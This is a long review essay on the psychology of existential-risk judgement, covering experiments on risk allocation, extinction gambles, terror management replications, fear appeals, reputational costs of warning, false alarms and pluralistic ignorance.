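Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested whether people choose well when they know the odds and have accepted the goal. To survive, humanity has to get through every one of the risks it faces. If the risks are independent, the chance of this is the product of the chances of surviving each one:

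overall survival = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × …

Suppose humanity faces two risks, with a 4% chance of surviving the first and a 40% chance of surviving the second. Its chance of surviving both is 1.6%. One project would raise the 4% to 9%, and another would raise the 40% to 80%. The first project helps more, although the second looks far better because it adds 40 percentage points instead of five. The first raises the overall chance to 9% × 40% = 3.6%, and the second raises it to 4% × 80% = 3.2%. The second helps less because protection against the milder risk makes no difference if the worse one kills everyone.

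The best way to divide a budget depends on the current chance of surviving each risk and how much that chance would rise if the whole budget went to that risk. Elga and colleagues call the first number divided by the second the "complacency" that a risk deserves. In the example, it is 4/5 = 0.8 for the first risk and 40/40 = 1 for the second. The risk with the lower figure should get more money. If several risks should get funding, each gets an equal share of the budget plus the average complacency of those risks minus its own. Here the average is 0.9, so the first risk should get 0.5 + 0.1 = 60% of the money and the second 40%.

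The table shows the results of dividing the money in different ways, assuming that half the money achieves half the improvement.

| Division of the budget | Surviving the first risk | Surviving the second risk | Surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | 4% | 40% | 1.6% |
| All on the second risk | 4% | 80% | 3.2% |
| All on the first risk | 9% | 40% | 3.6% |
| Half on each | 6.5% | 60% | 3.9% |
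| 60% on the first, 40% on the second | 7% | 56% | 3.92% |

An even split is almost perfect here because the two risks deserve nearly the same complacency, but it does much worse when they don't. Suppose the chances of surviving the two risks are 10% and 60%, and the whole budget would raise the first by 50 points or the second by 30. Spending everything on the first gives a 36% chance of surviving both, while an even split gives about 26%.

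Elga and colleagues asked Americans to imagine directing an organisation that works to reduce existential risk, with $100 million to divide among three independent disasters. Each participant saw six of 120 problems, which gave the odds of each disaster and the effect of spending on it. Across two experiments, 2,072 people passed the comprehension checks.

On average, people spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is 0 when all the money goes to one disaster and about 1.10 when each gets a third. Entropy averaged 0.83 for the best answers and 1.03 for the participants' answers. The comparison seems to use answers averaged over everyone who saw a problem, which can exaggerate the tendency. If half of a group put everything on one disaster and half on another, the average would be an even split between the two, even though nobody chose that.

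People also gave too little to the most likely disasters. They responded well to how much difference the money would make, but much less to how likely each disaster already was. The researchers fitted a simple rule that gives each consideration a separate weight. In the first experiment, participants gave the effect of spending about 80% of the weight needed to match the best answers, but gave the current odds only about 27%.

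In the second experiment, the researchers described the same problems as chances of avoiding disaster instead of chances of disaster. They also told some participants the factor by which the whole budget would multiply each chance, which is nearly all the information needed to find the best division. Neither change improved the answers. Of the people who saw the multiplying factors, 59% failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other groups. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete plans, each labelled with how much it would reduce the total risk, so they don't have to compare projects one at a time.

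The odds in these problems are far worse than those that humanity seems to face. When Elga presented the study on an online forum, a commenter objected that in one sample problem the chance of surviving all three disasters was below 0.1%. If every risk is small, people can simply add up how much each project lowers the risk and get almost the same answer as they would by multiplying the chances of survival. Elga agreed that the effect is modest in that case. With two disasters, raising the first chance of survival by x raises the overall chance by x times the second chance, and vice versa. If the two chances are 90% and 99%, improving the first raises overall survival by only 10% more than an equal improvement in the second. With 80% and 99%, the difference is about 24%.

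The difference is even smaller under the specialists' estimate. If the total risk this century is 6%, the chance of surviving any single danger is at least 94%, so an equal improvement is worth at most about 6% more against one danger than against another. People will therefore lose very little by ignoring the current odds.

Spreading the money too evenly could still reduce risk by less than is possible. Suppose the whole budget would lower one small risk by 0.5 percentage points or another by 0.1. Spending it all on the first removes 0.5 points of risk, while splitting it evenly removes only 0.3. But this assumes that the last million dollars does as much good as the first, which Elga and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. If the best projects against each danger are cheap and the rest do less good per dollar, a fairly even split may be a sensible rule of thumb.

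### Gambling with a chance of extinction

The participants in Elga's study divided imaginary money and never saw what happened next. Maier and colleagues designed a game in which people could win small amounts of real money and experienced the results of their choices. Each of 157 people chose 100 times between two lotteries. The safe one paid 1p half of the time. The risky one paid 10p with a probability of 47.5%, but it also had a 5% chance of "extinction", which turned a picture of a piggy bank into a mushroom cloud and stopped the player from winning anything more. Players kept their earlier winnings in the "Keep" version of the game and lost them in the "Lose" version.

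The best strategy in the Keep version is to play safe for the first 56 rounds and take the risk in the remaining 44. A risky choice earns 4.25p more than a safe one on average (4.75p against 0.5p), but it carries a 5% chance of losing whatever the later rounds are worth. The risk is worth taking only when the later rounds are worth less than 85p (5% of 85p is 4.25p), which happens after round 56. In the Lose version, players should start more boldly, while they have little to lose, and become more careful as their winnings grow.

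People roughly followed both patterns, taking more risks towards the end of the Keep version and fewer towards the end of the Lose version. Their choices in the Lose version came close to the best strategy, with 57% surviving all 100 rounds, compared with 67% under the best strategy, a difference that could be due to chance. In the Keep version 23% survived, compared with 10% under the best strategy, so Maier and colleagues conclude that people were too cautious there.

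Players also timed their risks badly, gambling too much while they had a long future to lose and too little when they had almost none. At round 50 of the Keep version, when a player should still take no risks, an estimated 47% of choices were risky. *Decision making under extinction risk*, a longer report with three experiments, likewise finds that people choose reasonable strategies overall but give too little weight to what they could still have earned. The Keep version is closer to human extinction in one respect, since both cut off the future without undoing past achievements. But losing a few pence of future winnings is a weak stand-in for losing all later generations, and players were told exactly how many rounds remained.

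Whether people can avoid a danger may also affect how they treat it. Maier and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people chose between a safer and a riskier lottery. People who lost all their winnings could keep playing, which makes the disaster more like near-extinction. They were too cautious when only the riskier lottery could wipe out their winnings, but took too many risks when both could.

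*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* (2026) reports an experiment in which players could pay for protection. Over 100 rounds, they faced an extinction risk of 2.5%, 5% or 10%, and extinction cost them their whole bonus and all further earnings. Each £0.02 they spent halved the risk in that round. Players spent too much on the small risks and too little on the larger ones, and they did not adjust their spending properly as the game went on. As a result, they went extinct more often than under the best strategy.

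Halving a risk helps more when the risk is larger. The first £0.02 removes five percentage points from a 10% risk but only 1.25 from a 2.5% risk. As a rough guide, that spending is worthwhile against the 10% risk once a player has more than £0.40 at stake, including future earnings, and against the 2.5% risk only above £1.60. Someone who spent about the same amount in every round would therefore overspend on the small risks and underspend on the large ones. That would resemble the even spreading in Elga's experiments, though players may have had other reasons.

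The overspending is evidence that people don't always ignore small probabilities. But even the smallest risk in the game, 2.5% a round, was large. A player who faced it in all 100 rounds and bought no protection would have only an 8% chance of surviving. By comparison, a 6% chance of extinction over a century is about 0.06% a year. Players also saw the exact risk and the price of reducing it in every round, and no government has such figures for an engineered pandemic.

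## Fear of death and dislike of the remedies

People might also avoid talk of extinction because it frightens them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) use the fear of death to explain why messages about extinction by AI do badly. The idea comes from terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg and colleagues proposed in 1986.

According to the theory, people know that they will die and find the thought hard to bear. They protect themselves by holding on to a culture that gives life a purpose beyond survival, and by feeling that they live up to its values. A reminder of death should therefore make them defend that culture more strongly, a response psychologists call worldview defence.

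In the standard experiment, half the participants describe how the thought of their own death makes them feel, and what they think will happen to them as they die and afterwards. The other half write about something else, such as dental pain or watching television. In a 1994 version, American participants then compared the writer of a pro-American essay with the writer of an anti-American one. Those who had written about death preferred the pro-American writer more strongly than the others did.

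Even if this experiment worked every time, it would not show that people reject warnings about extinction. The theory predicts that frightened people hold on to the values they already have, so someone who values protecting children might care more about extinction. But extinction would also destroy the culture that is supposed to comfort people, so it might frighten them more than their own death does. Unless researchers say in advance whether they expect more concern or less, the theory could explain either.

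### Repeating the experiment in 21 laboratories

*Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, describes a large attempt to repeat the 1994 experiment, mainly to test whether replications fail because the people running them lack expertise. The team recruited 21 American laboratories and more than 2,200 participants. About half of the laboratories designed their own version from the published article, while the others followed a procedure the team worked out with several of the original researchers.

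Neither group of laboratories found the effect. Overall, people who wrote about death favoured the pro-American author by 0.07 standard deviations more than the others did, with a plausible range from −0.03 to 0.17. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary.) In a 2010 meta-analysis, which pooled the published experiments, the average effect was 0.82.

Armand Chatard and two other defenders of the theory argued that the team's own plan required at least 40 people in each condition at each laboratory. They found a significant effect when they left out the laboratories that fell short. The timing may also have mattered, because the experiment ran from September 2016 to May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, and one of the original researchers said they would not have run it then.

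Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, reanalysed the data using 45 different rules for whom to include. Under 43 of them, the data fitted "no effect" better than an effect. Under the other two, the data favoured an effect only weakly, by factors of 1.5 and 1.7. With nearly everyone included, the data were about ten times as likely if there was no effect as if there was the same positive effect in every laboratory. The critics' strictest rule kept only 225 people from seven laboratories, about a tenth of the sample and too few to settle the question.

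*Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failed replications, one with 101 Norwegians and one with 784 Americans. Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the Terror of Publication Bias*, examined between 643 and 825 studies and concluded that some contain a real effect but many individual findings may be spurious. They advise replicators to expect a correlation of 0.18, or about 0.37 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 120 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of that size. The first test of the theory, in 1989, had 32 people in total. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) is harsher and suggests that the review may be "the nail in the coffin".

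A large study supported part of the theory. In *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025), students in 11 countries wrote about death or dental pain, then completed words with missing letters. "COFF_ _", for example, can become "coffee" or "coffin". Six of the 25 words could be about death, and the students who had written about death gave 0.17 more death-related answers on average, so the exercise does bring death to mind, but only slightly. The students also had more thoughts of death straight after writing than after a short delay, although many terror management theorists expect people to suppress such thoughts at first. The study took place during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when death may already have been on everyone's mind, and it did not test whether thinking about death makes people defend their culture.

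If fear of death shapes how people see humanity's future, people who believe in an afterlife might see it differently. They have less need for the comfort of a lasting human culture, and some may think that what happens on Earth matters less. *Focused on the Future or Preoccupied by the Present?* tested whether such beliefs predict moral concern for future generations in a representative sample of 1,100 Americans. Belief in an afterlife did not significantly predict this concern, whether people imagined the afterlife in terms of God, a cosmic spirit or something secular. This is some evidence against the idea that religious hopes make people indifferent to the future, but the study covered concern for future generations in general, not extinction specifically.

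### When a frightening message persuades

Health researchers have a different account of fear, based on campaigns about smoking, cancer and infection. It concerns fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger and recommend a way to avoid it. On this account, people who feel threatened ask whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). They act to reduce the danger if both answers are yes, and otherwise try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the danger is exaggerated.

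The largest test of this account, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, which puts about 61% of the people who saw the message above the average of those who did not. Messages worked better when they assured people that they could act or that acting would help, but those without such assurance did not backfire.

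Two other reviews find that efficacy matters more. Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) concludes that strong fear with high efficacy changes behaviour most, while strong fear with low efficacy produces the most defensive responses. *Threatening communication*, by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, is limited to the six experiments it found that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. The table gives the main results, in standard deviations.

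| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Effect | Studies or samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | fear appeal against a weaker one or none | 0.29 | 248 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | strong fear appeal with an assurance of efficacy against a weak fear appeal | 0.43 | 92 |
| Witte and Allen | fear appeals that say the response works against those that don't (behaviour only) | 0.26 | 12 |
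| Peters and colleagues | strong threat with high efficacy of both kinds against strong threat without it (behaviour only) | 0.31 | 6 |

In a 2007 review, however, Natascha de Hoog and colleagues found that the severity of a threat and the efficacy of the response hardly reinforced each other (0.09, which could be due to chance).

The average result also does not rule out avoidance. Participants usually read the whole message because the researcher asks them to, but a newspaper reader can skip it. Only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of fear, so some messages may have persuaded people by informing rather than frightening them.

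Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested terror management theory's predictions about such messages. Of their 248 studies, 89 used messages that mentioned death. The theory predicts that mentioning death will help when the recommended action boosts self-esteem, as dieting may, hurt when the action means giving up something that boosts it, and work better after a delay. None of these predictions held. These results are more relevant to why people reject warnings than the essay experiments are, because people were responding to actual warnings.

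Most of this research, however, concerns personal health. A tetanus vaccine protects the person who gets it whatever anyone else does, but individuals cannot protect themselves from human extinction on their own. Most of the Americans surveyed by Coleman and colleagues believed that humanity could lower the risk, but they expected least from ordinary citizens. In fear-appeal terms, they had some confidence that a response would work but little in their own ability to carry it out.

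That might be less of a problem than it sounds. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two kinds of assurance in 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Fear appeals had more influence when they said that the recommended action works. Telling people that they were able to do it made no detectable difference, and neither did telling them that the action does not work. If the same held for extinction, a warning could point to effective action by governments without convincing each reader that they could do much personally. But it might not hold, because people doubt their own ability to prevent extinction, whereas most already know that they can get a vaccine and learn little from being told so.

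### Dire messages about the climate

Climate change is a closer comparison, since no individual can prevent it alone. Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports a test of many messages on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Dire messages raised people's willingness to share climate information by 12%. Sharing takes almost no effort, so this is weak evidence about whether people would make sacrifices, but people who were shutting out a frightening message would be unlikely to pass it on.

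The best-known evidence that dire messages backfire comes from Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). Many people believe that the world is basically just and that people get roughly what they deserve. A disaster that would ruin innocent children's lives contradicts this belief, and Feinberg and Willer proposed that some people resolve the contradiction by doubting the disaster.

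The Association for Psychological Science's *Global warming warnings can backfire* describes a first experiment in which 97 students at Berkeley answered questions about how just they thought the world was, then read a news article about global warming. Half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and the other half read one that ended with possible solutions, such as new technology to cut emissions. Among students who believed strongly in a just world, the apocalyptic ending increased scepticism about climate change and the hopeful ending reduced it. Students whose belief was weak did not show this pattern.

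The second experiment tried to change the belief itself. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, 45 people in 15 American cities unscrambled sentences. Half got sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the others got ones such as "Often, justice will not prevail". The researchers then measured the participants' scepticism, and report that the results again supported their explanation.

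These experiments are too small to be strong evidence. The second had about 22 people in each group, so it had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, roughly three times the average effect of a fear appeal. In the first, the hopeful ending offered a solution as well as a less upsetting world, so readers may have responded to the solution, as research on fear appeals would predict. The difference between strong and weak believers in a just world favours Feinberg and Willer's account, but small samples are especially unreliable for differences of that kind.

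Feinberg and Willer accepted the criticism in 2021, when they and two colleagues called the original studies underpowered and noted that public opinion had since shifted. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) proposed replications with 6,860 people, about 48 times as many as in the two original experiments together. The original evidence alone does not justify advising anyone against describing how bad extinction would be.

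### Rejecting a problem because of its solution

A listener who isn't frightened by the danger may still dislike the proposed remedy. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Campbell and Kay argue that people sometimes deny a problem because its best-known solution conflicts with their values.

In one of their experiments, Republicans and Democrats read a scientific statement that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit this century, together with a proposed remedy. According to Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), 22% of the Republicans expected temperatures to rise at least that much when the remedy was a carbon tax or other regulation, compared with 55% when it was green technology from the free market. The remedy made no difference to the Democrats. But another of the four studies, on crime, found that people who supported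 gun control also became more sceptical of a problem when they disliked the solution, so the tendency doesn't seem to be limited to conservatives.

The gap between 22% and 55% is large but imprecisely estimated. The samples had 120 to 188 people, only some of them Republicans. If about 30 Republicans read each version, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 56 percentage points. Repeating the study with a few hundred Republicans in each group would give a much more precise estimate.

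*Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (Bangor Daily News, 2014) compares this reaction to a patient's response to a diagnosis. A patient who faces a year of gruelling treatment may well ask for a second opinion, while one who only has to take a pill may not bother. It is reasonable to want better evidence before agreeing to a gruelling treatment, but it is a mistake to conclude that the illness isn't there because the treatment is gruelling.

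Even the second response can be defended. If a speaker has always wanted more regulation and now warns of a danger that requires it, a listener can reasonably suspect that the wish for regulation prompted the warning. But this suspicion is about the speaker's honesty, and it should fade when people who dislike the remedy give the same warning.

The telescope search for asteroids was a mild remedy, so its easy acceptance fits Campbell and Kay's account, though the search had other advantages too. Remedies for other existential risks, such as limits on AI development or inspections of biological laboratories, can be much less welcome.

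Researchers have tested almost none of these explanations on extinction itself. The essay experiments concerned a person's own death, the fear appeals mostly concerned illness, and Campbell and Kay studied climate change and crime. The surveys described earlier offer only weak evidence that naming the dangers does not frighten people into denial. Americans who saw a list of possible causes gave a higher chance of extinction than separate samples who saw none, whereas denial should have lowered their estimates. However, differences between the samples could have hidden such an effect.

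Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could randomly assign people to read the same evidence about an engineered virus, along with no remedy, a remedy they like or one they dislike, and then ask how likely they think the danger is. Another group could read about dental pain, and everyone could complete Rife's word puzzles. If the virus article brought death to mind no more than the dental pain article did, fear of death would be a poor explanation for any disbelief in the danger.

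## The social cost of raising the alarm

People who believe a warning and want something done about it may still not repeat it, because raising the alarm puts their reputation at risk. Someone who warns of a 5% risk will look wrong 19 times in 20, even if the warning was justified. An expert who cared only about reputation, and expected no blame for silence, would speak up only if the credit for being right were more than 19 times as great as the blame for being wrong, or more than 99 times as great for a 1% risk.

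For everyone else, the false alarms may be worth tolerating. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, a blog post about the fable of the shepherd boy, argues that if a wolf attack is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, people should accept as many as 99 false alarms to stop one attack. In a passage reprinted in *Gatekeeping* (2026), the philosopher Heather Douglas observes that emergency rooms likewise accept a very high rate of false positives so that they miss as few heart attacks as possible.

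People who warn about extinction are especially unlikely to get credit for being right. If the catastrophe happens, nobody will be left to admit that they were right. If people act on the warning and prevent the catastrophe, they may conclude that there was never any danger, as one reader pointed out in a reply to the post.

### Warning under one's own name

In *Crying wolf* (2024), Caviola, Coleman and colleagues ran ten studies with 5,342 participants to test whether people keep quiet about risks for fear of damaging their reputation. In the first, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts on biological risks who saw a 5% chance of a dangerous new virus within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Without the vaccine, the virus would kill millions of people, but if the virus never appeared, the money would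 be wasted. Even if the virus killed only one million people, the vaccine would save 50,000 lives in expectation at $200,000 each, far less than the $10 million that American regulators often treat as a reasonable price for saving a life.

The researchers told half of the participants that a warning would carry their name and the other half that it would be anonymous. They assured both groups that decision-makers would take it seriously. On a scale from 1 to 7, the likelihood of warning averaged 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group, while worry about blame averaged 4.12 in the named group and 2.90 in the anonymous group. People were more reluctant to warn under their own name, but on average they still leaned slightly towards doing it.

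Three further studies compared unlikely dangers with likely ones. In one, 539 Americans imagined warning of a storm. Some were told it had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others that it had a 99% chance of killing one million, so the expected deaths were almost equal. They said how willing they would be to pay a quarter of their monthly income to keep their name off the warning. In another, 498 elected local policymakers in the United States imagined writing a newspaper article about a threat to their municipality's revenue, either a 1% chance of losing $100 million or a 99% chance of losing $1 million. In the last, 500 AI researchers considered two dangers from AI that were equally important to prepare for, one unlikely but severe and the other likely but milder.

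| Who answered | What the answers measured | Unlikely, severe danger | Likely, milder danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 539 Americans | willingness to pay for anonymity | 3.67 | 3.24 |
| 539 Americans | fear of blame | 4.39 | 3.65 |
| 498 local policymakers | preference for signing the article (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 4.14 |
| 500 AI researchers | worry about criticism | 3.56 | 2.96 |

All the differences are in the direction the researchers predicted, but they are modest, and nobody actually paid for anonymity. The policymakers leaned towards signing the article in both cases, perhaps because politicians can win votes by looking after the budget. The unlikely danger was also always the larger one, so people may have feared ridicule for predicting something enormous as well as something improbable.

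In a translated version of the storm study, 381 participants in China were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity, whether or not the storm was likely, and more worried about blame. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people in a more collectivist culture may care more about what others think of them. Fear of the authorities could also explain the difference. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the disease that became known as COVID-19.

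The fear of blame has some basis. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. Caviola and colleagues found that people, including a sample of judges and lawyers, considered a warning less justified if the danger never appeared. This shows that failed warnings attract blame, but not that they attract as much as people expect. Researchers could test this by asking one group how much blame they would expect for a particular failed warning and another group how much they would assign.

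Some of this blame may be reasonable, since listeners often can't check a warner's evidence and can judge only by the outcome. But one uneventful year is almost no evidence about whether a 5% estimate was right. Warners might protect themselves by stating the odds. In one of the ten studies, people trusted a mistaken warner more, and blamed them less, if the warner had said how likely the danger was. Collins and Hahn (2019), however, concluded in *We might be wrong* that hedging does not protect a speaker's reputation. The findings may differ because a stated probability works better than a vague "might", but this is only a guess.

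Participants were also more willing to warn when they had objective evidence, such as an asteroid that anyone could see in the sky. Few existential risks have such visible evidence. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, points out that data about new technological dangers are scarce, so anyone who identifies one has to speculate. Scientists who do so may face disapproval for being doomsayers and for holding unconventional views.

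It is hard to know how often this silences experts. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) argues that a physicist who publicly questioned the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could expect blame for ruining the field's most exciting opportunity in a generation, whether or not the objection was correct. This argument is about incentives and doesn't show that any physicist privately had such doubts. There is better evidence that speaking out can be unpleasant. A guide from the Union of Concerned Scientists (2026) reports that some scientists face threats, harassment and attacks on their reputation for their public work. *Grand (meta) challenges in planetary health* cites the climate scientist James Hansen's suggestion that "scientific reticence" delayed public recognition of the danger of climate change.

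### What false alarms do to an audience

Experts may also keep quiet to save their credibility for a more certain danger. Tornado warnings offer a test of whether false alarms reduce credibility, because about three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people in areas where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal.

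*Cry Wolf Effect?*, based on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, found less reason than earlier research to worry that false alarms make the public complacent. Surveys depend on what people say about their own behaviour, and people are bad at estimating how many false alarms their county has had. The death tolls are therefore more worrying, though places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that were not accounted for in the comparison.

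In a laboratory experiment reported in LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, people trusted the aid less and followed its advice less often when 38 of its 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms (68%) than when 29 of 45 were (64%). The effect was moderate, which is still surprising for such a small difference in the false alarm rate.

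The town of Carnation, in Washington state, lies below a dam whose alarm has repeatedly gone off by mistake. Nautilus reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time, waited for residents and found that "nobody's coming up".

Ignoring an alarm can be sensible even when raising it was sensible. Another reader of the wolf post imagined a shepherd who would lose a hundred times as much from an attack as from an alarm, while his neighbours would lose only ten times as much. The shepherd might still find a twentieth false alarm worthwhile when his neighbours no longer found it worthwhile to respond. Similarly, an expert who gives great weight to future generations may want more warnings than an audience that gives them little weight.

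People also seem to respond better when a warning includes the odds. Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad weather warnings most effective if probability included, new research suggests* draws this lesson from the road-salting experiment. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* retells the fable with a boy who gives the odds honestly and villagers who hear only "wolf". A commenter objected that villagers will naturally learn to ignore a boy who shouts that a wolf is there whenever he thinks the chance is above 5%, as people ignore oversensitive car alarms. In the commenter's view, they have misunderstood him if he instead says every day that there is a 5% chance of a wolf that evening.

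Most warnings about existential risk are closer to the first kind. They concern a probability spread over decades, so they don't fail on a particular date, and heeding them doesn't mean spending the evening in a shelter. The weather results probably apply best to the exceptions, such as a claim that a particular epidemic or AI system is about to cause a disaster.

### Smoke in the waiting room

People can also stay silent even when they don't fear blame, because they take each other's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley invited male students at Columbia University to an interview about city life. A few minutes after each student began filling in a questionnaire in a waiting room, smoke started coming through a small vent in the wall, and it continued until the room was hazy. The researchers watched through a one-way mirror and ended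 the experiment after six minutes if nobody had reported the smoke.

Of the 24 students who waited alone, 18 went to tell someone about the smoke, typically within about two minutes of noticing it. Another ten each waited with two strangers who secretly worked for the researchers. These two glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went back to their questionnaires. One of the ten reported the smoke. The others coughed, rubbed their eyes and carried on writing.

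In a third version, three ordinary students waited together, and someone reported the smoke in only three of eight groups. If each student had been as likely to report it as students who waited alone, someone would have done so in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Students who did not report the smoke had often settled on a harmless explanation, such as steam or air-conditioning vapour.

Latané and Darley thought that each student was unsure what the smoke meant and looked at the others before reacting, while trying to appear calm. Each student therefore saw two calm faces and took them as evidence that there was no fire.

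The experiment's groups were small, and later experiments suggest a weaker effect. A 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues found that bystanders make people less likely to help on average, but that this effect is smaller when the emergency is clearly dangerous. Most existential risks are more like the smoke in the experiment, because it isn't obvious whether they are emergencies. But people have years to read about these risks, while the participants had six minutes to respond to the smoke, so the comparison is only suggestive.

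People can hardly correct each other's impressions of a danger they don't discuss. Society for Risk Analysis' *Half of People Living in Flood-Prone Areas Never Discuss Climate Risks* reports that about half of the residents of flood-prone areas in three countries never talk about climate risks. Those who had been through a flood talked about these risks more, but no one has comparable experience of human extinction.

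Participants in Caviola and colleagues' fifth study were also much more willing to warn about an unlikely danger if others had already done so, since they would not have to take the blame alone. A simulation showed how this can start a cascade. Suppose one of five experts will speak alone, a second after one other has, a third after two, and so on. All five end up speaking. If the first stays silent, so do the other four, though their opinions haven't changed. This is a reason to set up anonymous warning systems, as Caviola and colleagues recommend, and it may be why open letters with many signatures work.

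### Guessing how much other people care

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people hold a view but wrongly think that others do not. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2026), in *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, looked for it in two surveys, each of about 500 American adults chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, ethnicity and politics. People in the first survey sorted the present generation and the next 50, each 25 years long, into circles of stronger or weaker moral concern. The researchers noted the point at which each person's concern fell to zero and stayed there. People in the second survey guessed that point for the average American.

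The first group's concern extended an average of 28 generations into the future, or about 700 years, but the second group's average guess was 21. The first group also thought that society should consider 17 generations when making collective decisions, while the second group guessed 13. For government decisions, the figures were 16 and 13.

Law and colleagues write that Americans "drastically underestimate" each other's concern, but the gap of seven generations is only about a third of a standard deviation. The people who guessed 21 generations underestimated how far concern extends, but they still thought that the average American cares about strangers more than 500 years from now. The answers also varied widely. Their standard deviation was 21, compared with about 15 if every answer from 0 to 50 had been equally common, so many people must have answered near 0 or 50.

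Respondents gave up nothing by saying that people in the year 2700 matter, so they may have exaggerated their own concern while judging other people's more realistically. The researchers reply that people who think others care less are unlikely to be pretending in order to fit in. But people can also exaggerate a virtue because they think it is rare. The study included no measure of behaviour that could settle this.

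The gap is much larger for specific policies. For *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations* (2025), Law, Gittle and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans about 20 proposals, such as a council to study long-term trends. Support ranged from 70% to 87%. A second sample of 1,000 underestimated it by 28 to 46 percentage points, guessing about 41% on average. This fits the definition of pluralistic ignorance, because most people support the proposals but the typical person thinks only a minority does.

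Here too, support may be weaker than it looks. The researchers chose the 20 most popular proposals from an earlier study, did not mention any costs, and counted "somewhat support" as support. People guessing how many others supported the proposals may have been thinking of firmer supporters. They may also have reasoned that if most Americans wanted such laws, the country would already have more of them, which is a sensible inference even if it is wrong.

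In a final experiment, Law, Gittle and colleagues showed some of 796 participants the real figures for ten proposals. Those participants then rated their own support at 5.03 out of 6, compared with 4.71 among the rest. Two of the researchers suggest in The Conversation that people who want safeguards may stay quiet because they assume most others don't care. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test whether seeing the figures made participants more willing to raise the subject.

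### Who is speaking

Listeners judge a warning partly by who gives it. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss had Yale students read articles on disputed questions, including whether an atomic submarine was feasible. Some students thought the submarine article was by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, while others thought it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across all the topics, after subtracting students who moved away from the article's position, about 23% moved towards it when the source was trustworthy and about 7% when it was not. Students learned the facts equally well from both kinds of source. Four weeks later the difference in persuasion had disappeared, apparently because people remembered the argument better than its source.

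People probably take longer to accept a warning about extinction from a speaker they distrust, but it is less clear which speakers they distrust on this subject. One conjecture is that they distrust speakers who remind them of religious prophets. In October 1844 thousands of followers of the American preacher William Miller waited for the world to end on a date he had accepted, and many similar predictions have failed since. A listener who knows this history may take a virologist who warns of extinction for another prophet before hearing any evidence. Prophets rarely give a 5% chance, so a speaker who does might avoid the comparison, though this is also conjecture.

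Links to wealthy technologists may cause a different kind of suspicion. The heads of several leading AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, and people who made fortunes in technology have funded much of the work on existential risk. A listener might suspect them of advertising how powerful their products are, or of seeking rules that only large companies can afford to follow. It is not known whether such suspicions explain much of the public's disbelief. Researchers could test this by attributing the same warning to an academic, a preacher and a billionaire.

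People don't always discount advice as much as they should when the adviser stands to gain from it. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they disclosed this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not adjust enough to make up for it. But unlike these estimators, who needed the adviser, people who hear about extinction can drop the subject.

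A scientist who wants people to pollute less has a reason to overstate the danger, and people who realise this may discount even honest, accurate reports. Colo and Pommey (2026), in *Communication Failure*, use game theory to argue that strategic problems might explain why years of scientific reports have not made people take climate risks seriously enough. *Big bang, low bar* notes that people whose interests a warning threatens also have reason to attack the character and motives of whoever gives it. It advises decision-makers to be wary when they despise a messenger whose message they dislike.

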